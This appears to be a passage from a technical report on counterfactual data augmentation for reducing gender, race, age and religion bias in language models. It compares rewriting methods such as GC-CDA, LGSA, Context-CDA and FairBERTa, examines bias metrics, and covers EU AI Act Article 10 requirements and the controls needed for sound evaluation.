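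Balancing the age groups would require moving about 21,800 mentions, but GC-CDA changed only 1,306 sentences. The researchers suggest making the filter's strictness adjustable, but a looser filter lets in harder sentences, so the extra rewrites are likely to be worse than the existing ones. For example, if a strict filter accepts 1,000 rewrites with 2% errors and a looser one adds 4,000 with 20% errors, the number of rewrites rises fivefold, while the number of faulty ones rises from 20 to 820. A team should check the rewrites that a looser filter would add separately before adopting it.

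### What filters leave unchanged

GC-CDA's first filter skips any sentence that contains a year from 1000 to 2029 or a word such as "president", "mayor", "vote", "government", "war", "history" or "died". Some statements about real events still get through. One sentence in the corpus says that a billionaire investor has enough support to put a plan to split California into six states on the ballot. It contains none of the listed words, and GC-CDA changed "he" to "she".

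The filter also determines where the new mentions go. In an invented corpus with 1,000 mentions, 400 are in sentences about politics and war, and the filter blocks all of these. To reach equal mentions, the team has to make every change in the other 600:

| | Men before | Women before | Men after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and war | 340 | 60 | 340 | 60 |
| Everything else | 360 | 240 | 160 | 440 |
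| Total | 700 | 300 | 500 | 500 |

DR falls from 0.2 to 0, but the link between men and politics becomes stronger. The share of mentions that are about politics or war rises from 49% to 68% for men and falls from 20% to 12% for women. The team equalized mentions by making the rest of the corpus mostly about women.

Calculating DR separately for each topic would reveal the problem. The team could then balance the topics it can safely edit and leave politics as it is. The overall DR would be above 0, but the corpus would be less misleading. The team could also allow changes to political sentences in fiction, where a president can become a woman without making any statement false, but a keyword filter can't tell a novel from a news report.

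Checks on meaning, labels and stereotypes can have a similar effect. Short sentences with one pronoun pass easily, while a long biography or a story about someone's faith is more likely to fail. The accepted rewrites can then all be correct but contain little information about the group, because they come from texts in which group membership hardly mattered.

### Rewriting text for pretraining

Small Heap is tiny by the standards of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large general corpus. But the volume of rewriting is no longer the main obstacle. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) used a fairly small model to rewrite 20 billion tokens of Portuguese web text, 400 times as much as Small Heap, in four styles. The aim was to improve the training text, so the model was meant to preserve the facts, including who the text was about. Rebalancing groups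 at that scale would also require a way to find the sentences in which changing the group makes no sense.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) rebalanced a pretraining corpus of 100 million words from books, subtitles, Wikipedia, speech to children and similar text. Words for men made up 2.07% of the corpus and words for women 1.03%, a DR of about 0.17. Religious terms were far rarer, at 0.034% for Christianity and 0.007% for Islam.

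Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word made one corpus 59% larger. Small models trained on it learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but almost caught up with longer training. A control corpus with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences had the same effect, so the slower learning seems to come from repetition rather than from bad swaps.

Another version used a trained rewriter, following Qian and colleagues, to change references to gender and race. This slightly improved the models' language ability, perhaps because the rewriter also tidied badly written sentences. The tests covered grammar and basic knowledge of the world, so they would probably miss a false statement about a particular person.

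Trhlik and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, rewrite toxic sentences without changing their meaning. This reduced bias surprisingly little, and they suspect the rewrites brought Llama's own style and biases into the corpus.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

European law sets no target for DR. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must look for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, harm people's health or safety, or affect their fundamental rights, and must take appropriate measures against any they find.

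The data has to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. Its statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used, and it must reflect the place and setting of use. These requirements are closer to matching a relevant population than to mentioning every group equally often. A system for recruiting nurses in one country may need a different balance from one for recruiting engineers in another.

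Under the same paragraph, data should be representative and contain few errors, but these goals conflict in the results for religion. Neither method's result there would strongly support a claim of compliance.

Article 10 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Developers also lack most of the technical standards meant to show them how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

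Under the 2026 amendment, developers may use sensitive personal data, such as records of people's religion, to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, can't do so effectively. They must also record their reasons. A developer who wanted to use real applicants' religion for this purpose might therefore have to explain why rewritten CVs were not enough.

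## Whether models trained on the rewrites become fairer

A developer who trains a model on rewritten CVs still has to show that the model is fairer as a result. Researchers test this with intrinsic and extrinsic measures. Intrinsic measures detect associations inside a language model, such as one between nurses and women. Extrinsic measures compare the model's results for different groups on a task, such as sorting job applications. A model can improve on one kind of measure without improving on the other.

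### Measuring associations inside a model

StereoSet, a widely used intrinsic test, gives a model a sentence with a gap, such as "our housekeeper is ___". The options are a stereotype ("Mexican"), its opposite ("American") and an unrelated word ("computer"). The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of examples in which the model finds the stereotype more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language modeling score (LMS) is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one, so higher is better. A third score, ICAT, combines them:

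ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, such as "people who live in trailers are alcoholics" and the same claim about people who live in mansions. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the stereotype as more likely, and 50 is again ideal.

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) compares the numbers a model uses to represent sentences. For example, it checks whether sentences with male words are closer to sentences about careers, and sentences with female words closer to sentences about family. An effect size of 0 means no difference. SEAT extends WEAT, an older test for single words.

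Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) warn in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* that a good score on a bias benchmark doesn't prove a model is unbiased. A model can get the ideal score of 50 on StereoSet by picking options at random, or by having strong stereotypes in half of the examples and equally strong opposite associations in the rest.

### Measuring results on a task

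The simplest extrinsic measure is the bias gap, the difference in accuracy between two groups, but it can miss unfair treatment. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and half of each group is qualified. A classifier's only errors are rejecting ten qualified women and accepting ten unqualified men. Its accuracy is 90% for both groups, so the bias gap is 0, even though it accepts 80% of the qualified women and all of the qualified men.

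BiasBios tests a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. It avoids this problem by comparing true positive rates for women and men, such as the shares of female and male surgeons correctly classified as surgeons. NLI-Bias compares results on male and female inference examples. Another test swaps the gendered words in sentence pairs from STS-B, a similarity dataset, and checks whether the model's similarity ratings change.

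### LGSA and the word "cash"

Karri and Mallireddy used the bias gap to evaluate LGSA, their method of rewriting with GPT-4. They trained a classifier on three versions of a dataset:

| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 7.2 points |
| With plain swaps | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 0.7 points |
| With LGSA rewrites | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 1.9 points |

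LGSA gave the highest accuracy, but plain swapping gave the smallest gap. If equal accuracy is the goal, the cheaper method did better.

The task is also a poor stand-in for hiring or lending. The sentences come from Winogender, a set of template sentences about people in various occupations, and the classifier only has to detect whether a sentence contains the word "cash". The classifier is a logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which weight each word by how often it occurs in a sentence and how rare it is elsewhere. A simple word search would make no errors for either gender. It can also confirm the label of every rewrite, which is impossible for a label such as "hired".

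Judging from the percentages, the test was probably very small. The counts below are inferred and assume that every test sentence is about either a man or a woman. The smallest numbers that fit the first row are 68 correct answers out of 69 for men and 21 out of 23 for women. The gap of 7.2 points would then come from three errors, two of them on sentences about women. With one fewer error on women, the gap would be 2.9 points. If three errors fell at random among the 92 sentences, at least two would be on sentences about women roughly 15% of the time. The LGSA row could come from a single error, with 53 out of 54 correct for men and 54 out of 54 for women.

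The three models were probably not tested on the same set of sentences either. An overall accuracy of 96.7% in the first row means about three quarters of the sentences were about men. In the LGSA row, the share must be about half. The figures for plain swaps are possible only if the share was below one in seven, which makes little sense for a dataset that swapping was meant to balance. Either the test contained a third group or one of the figures is wrong.

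Different tests would matter because Karri and Mallireddy may have split the data after adding the rewrites. They write that they fixed the split beforehand, but also that they divided "the datasets" into 70% for training and 30% for testing, which could include the LGSA dataset with its rewrites. In that case, one paraphrase of a sentence could be in the training data and another in the test data, and the classifier would score well on near copies of sentences it had already seen. Anyone with the files in their code repository could check by tracing each test sentence to its source and looking for other versions of that source in the training data.

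### Context-CDA on five models

Parihar and colleagues tested Context-CDA, which swaps words and then has Llama 3 add context, on five small language models. They give exact intrinsic scores for two of them:

| Model and extra training | SS (50 is best) | LMS (higher is better) | ICAT (higher is better) | CrowS-Pairs (50 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
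| BERT, plain swaps | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, none | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, plain swaps | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Context-CDA's main advantage over plain swapping is that it damages the model's language ability less. The two methods' stereotype scores differ by only about one point.

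A rough calculation can show whether a lower stereotype score (SS) is just a result of that damage. If some of a model's choices became random, its SS and language modeling score (LMS) would both move the same proportion of the way to 50. In BERT, plain swapping moved LMS 38% of the way to 50 but SS only 14%, so random choices that lowered LMS this much would have reduced the measured bias more. Context-CDA moved LMS 4% of the way and SS 22%, so random choices alone can't explain its lower SS.

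Parihar and colleagues present the results for the other three models (DistilBERT, T5 and Llama 3.2 1B) in graphs. They report that Llama's stereotype score fell during the first 25 passes through the data and then levelled off, and that T5 improved strongly on CrowS-Pairs. In BERT and DistilBERT, Context-CDA overtook plain swapping only after about 75 to 85 passes.

The extrinsic tests covered only BERT and GPT-2. Context-CDA beat plain swapping in one of six comparisons (BERT on STS-B) and roughly matched it in the other five, so the extra context did little for fairness on actual tasks.

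The paper also looked at the 20 gendered words that GPT-2 was most likely to produce next. Before the extra training, the most common result was 7 male and 13 female words. Both methods changed this to 8 and 12, which is more balanced, but only by one word. The paper describes a reduced skew towards male words, although the model had started with more female words than male ones.

The study's comparison with other debiasing methods is less reliable. Its scores for Self-Debias and SentenceDebias match those published by Meade and colleagues, except that some figures are swapped between the two methods. Meade and colleagues also measured an LMS of 91.01 for untreated GPT-2, far above the study's 77.46, so the two sets of scores do not seem comparable.

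### The effect of extra training by itself

Parihar and colleagues compared models trained on their rewrites with untreated models and with models trained on plain swaps. They did not train a model on the original news text, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself.

Results from Meade and colleagues show why this matters. They gave GPT-2 extra training on Wikipedia text with swapped words. For another method, dropout, they trained it on unswapped Wikipedia text while randomly switching off more of the network than usual:

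| Test | Untreated GPT-2 | Swapped text | Unswapped text with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, gender (0 is best) | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
| SEAT, race (0 is best) | 0.448 | 0.139 | 0.162 |
| SEAT, religion (0 is best) | 0.376 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| StereoSet SS, race (50 is best) | 58.90 | 57.31 | 57.50 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion (50 is best) | 62.86 | 51.43 | 52.38 |

The two kinds of training had almost the same effect, including on gender, where both made the score worse. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs about religion, so the two results in the last row differ by a single pair. Swapping had a larger effect in some other cases. For example, it lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for race from 62.33 to 56.70, while dropout lowered it to 59.03. Dropout is an imperfect control because it may reduce bias in its own right.

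*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* reports a cleaner test for gender. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on sentences from the Small Heap corpus. One copy of each model learned from unaltered sentences containing gendered words, in roughly the same quantity as the rewritten data. Other copies learned from text with plain substitutions or from GC-CDA's model-checked rewrites. For the largest model, the results were:

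| Test | Untreated | Unaltered text | Plain substitution | GC-CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (0.5 is best) | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
| RedditBias (0 is best) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| BBQ (0 is best) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HONEST (lower is better) | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| HellaSwag accuracy (higher is better) | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% |

RedditBias compares the probabilities a model assigns to sentences about different groups. BBQ measures how stereotyped a model's answers are when a question gives too little information, and HONEST measures how often a model completes sentences in hurtful ways. HellaSwag tests common sense rather than bias.

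In one model, fine-tuning on GC-CDA text seems to reduce bias on all four tests compared with the untreated model, but fine-tuning on unaltered text did better on three of them. Across all three models, GC-CDA beat the untreated model in nine of twelve comparisons and the model trained on unaltered text in only four. The drop in HellaSwag accuracy also comes mostly from fine-tuning itself, since training on unaltered text caused the largest drop.

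Small differences in this table may be noise. The CrowS-Pairs scores are all multiples of 1/320, which suggests a test of 320 pairs. If so, the model preferred the stereotype in 205 pairs before fine-tuning, 193 after fine-tuning on unaltered text and 200 after fine-tuning with GC-CDA. A difference of seven pairs is too small to show that the rewrites made the model worse than the unaltered text did. The results also lack margins of error, and another training run might produce a different order.

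### Over-correction

The rewrites had a much clearer effect on a simpler test. The researchers asked each model to complete 20 sentence openings, such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a", 100 times each. Half of the occupations are stereotypically female and half stereotypically male. They scored the completions with DR, where 0 means that both genders are mentioned equally.

For Llama 3.1 8B, GC-CDA reduced the skew on the male-stereotyped jobs from 0.290 to 0.026. On the female-stereotyped jobs, the skew rose from 0.211 to 0.245. These scores are easier to compare as the share of gendered words that refer to women:

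| Model and type of job | Untreated | Unaltered text | Plain substitution | GC-CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, female-stereotyped | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, male-stereotyped | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, female-stereotyped | 73% | 72% | 88% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, male-stereotyped | 25% | 19% | 59% | 51% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, female-stereotyped | 78% | 85% | 98% | 95% |
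| Qwen3 0.6B, male-stereotyped | 36% | 29% | 85% | 65% |

Training on either kind of rewrite made the models mention women more often in every type of job. In male-stereotyped jobs, this brought the two Llama models close to balance, but Qwen ended up mentioning women more often than men. In female-stereotyped jobs, where women already had most of the mentions, the change increased the skew.

The cause is one-sided augmentation. Small Heap mentions men more often, so the system replaced sentences about men with versions about women and never the reverse. An invented corpus of 500 sentences shows the result. It mentions 350 men and 150 women, and a rewriter turns 100 randomly chosen men into women:

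| Job | Men before | Women before | Men after | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 300 | 50 | 214 | 136 |
| Nurse | 50 | 100 | 36 | 114 |
| Total | 350 | 150 | 250 | 250 |

The total is now balanced. Women's share of the engineers has risen from 14% to 39%, but their share of the nurses has also risen, from 67% to 76%. No sentence about a female nurse became one about a male nurse, so nothing in the new text weakens the stereotype that nurses are women. Two-sided augmentation would add an opposite-gender copy of every sentence, bringing women's share of both jobs to 50%.

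Training the 8B model on the rewrites shifted every job towards women, but it also weakened the link between job and gender more than training on unaltered text did. In the untreated model, women's share was 50 percentage points higher in the female-stereotyped jobs than in the male-stereotyped ones. Unaltered text reduced this difference to 40 points, GC-CDA to 27 and plain substitution to 21. The difference narrowed in the smaller models too, though partly because shares already close to 100% can hardly rise further.

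A team could avoid the unwanted shift by balancing each occupation separately. It would also need to test the model before fine-tuning, because a model can already have learned associations from earlier data. The fine-tuning data in this experiment contained 18.7 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the models' earlier training data.

### Training from the start on rewritten text

Rewriting the data before a model has learned any associations might work better. Qian and colleagues tried this in 2022 with FairBERTa, a version of the language model RoBERTa. They ran its training corpus through the perturber, their trained rewriter. The comparison includes an unaltered-data baseline, because RoBERTa has the same design and learned from the same amount of original text:

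| Test | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
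| Significant WEAT and SEAT tests | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

The HolisticBias score is the percentage of pairs of group descriptions that the model treats significantly differently in the same template. Lower is better for HolisticBias and for the percentage of significant WEAT and SEAT tests, and 50 is best for CrowS-Pairs. FairBERTa did better than RoBERTa in ten of the fourteen comparisons and worse in three. Gender scores improved on every test, but the results for race and age are mixed. The 160 GB comparison is slightly less controlled because another team had trained that RoBERTa model.

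The rewriting did not visibly make the model less useful. After ordinary fine-tuning on six language tasks, the smaller FairBERTa averaged 83.32 and the matching RoBERTa averaged 83.26. The larger FairBERTa averaged 84.65 and the larger RoBERTa 84.29.

Qian and colleagues also fine-tuned models on rewritten task data. They measured fairness with the fairscore, the percentage of a classifier's predictions that change when the perturber rewrites the test texts. For the larger RoBERTa, fine-tuning on rewritten data lowered the average fairscore from 4.66% to 3.23%. Across all four models, the average reduction was 0.84 percentage points. The larger FairBERTa had the lowest average, 3.19%, after training on rewritten text in both pretraining and fine-tuning. But on RTE, a small inference task, the fairscore didn't improve for any model and got worse for three of the four.

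The fairscore favours this method because the same rewriter produced both the training data and the test data. If the rewriter always leaves certain references unchanged, a classifier can stay biased about them without affecting the score. A changed prediction can also be correct, if the original label no longer fits the rewritten text.

### Whether intrinsic scores predict fair treatment

Most of the evidence for FairBERTa and Context-CDA is intrinsic, so it matters in practice only if models with weaker internal associations also treat people more equally. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption on hundreds of models. They made less biased and more biased versions of word embeddings, trained task models on each version, and checked whether bias in the task models changed with bias in the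 embeddings.

One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may fail to link "she" to the farmer. The other task was to detect hate speech in English and Spanish. The intrinsic and extrinsic measures were fairly closely correlated in a handful of settings, but in most they had no correlation or a negative one.

The two measures may have captured different biases. An association between women and family, for example, may be unrelated to how a system detects abuse. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with intrinsic measures built from the words in the task tests. It found moderate to high correlations for pronouns, but still little or none for hate speech.

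The choice of test sentences matters too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with several extrinsic ones when both used the same dataset. With a different dataset for the intrinsic measure, the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025, so one measure accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the other).

A matched intrinsic test can therefore be informative, but a better score on StereoSet is weak evidence that a hiring classifier will treat women more fairly. Later training can also undo debiasing. Meade and colleagues suggest that debiased models keep their task performance because fine-tuning lets them relearn useful information that debiasing removed. The models could presumably relearn a bias the same way if the task data contains it. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* also cites a 2023 study by Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues,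 which found that changing pretraining data, as CDA does, often hides bias rather than removing it and has little effect on later tasks.

### Controls for a convincing test

To show that rewriting the group made a model fairer, a team has to compare it with models that received everything except that change:

| Comparison model | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Untreated model | The model was already this fair |
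| Same training on unaltered text | Any extra training would have had the same effect |
| Same training on paraphrases that keep the group | The rewriter's style or added detail caused the change |
| Same training on plain swaps | A word list would have done as well |

For a fair comparison, all the models must train on the same amount of text for the same number of passes. Two-sided augmentation doubles the text, so its control model needs duplicated or additional original text, as in the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues on a pretraining corpus.

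The test set has to be the same for every model, and the team should set it aside before rewriting anything. All versions of one source text should stay together, in either the training set or the test set. People should write or at least check the test texts, because a test made by the same rewriter would tend to miss the same problems the rewriter missed in the training data.

The test should also resemble the intended use. A hiring classifier should be tested on real or realistic CVs with reliable labels, comparing how often it rejects qualified people in each group. Reporting results separately for female-stereotyped and male-stereotyped jobs would reveal over-correction that an average can hide. The evaluation should also report overall accuracy, since a classifier can close a gap by getting worse for the group it used to favour.

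Finally, a team needs roughly 2,200 test texts per group to measure a bias gap to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, if accuracy is about 97%. The team should also train each model several times with different random seeds, because a large test set doesn't measure how much the result varies between training runs.
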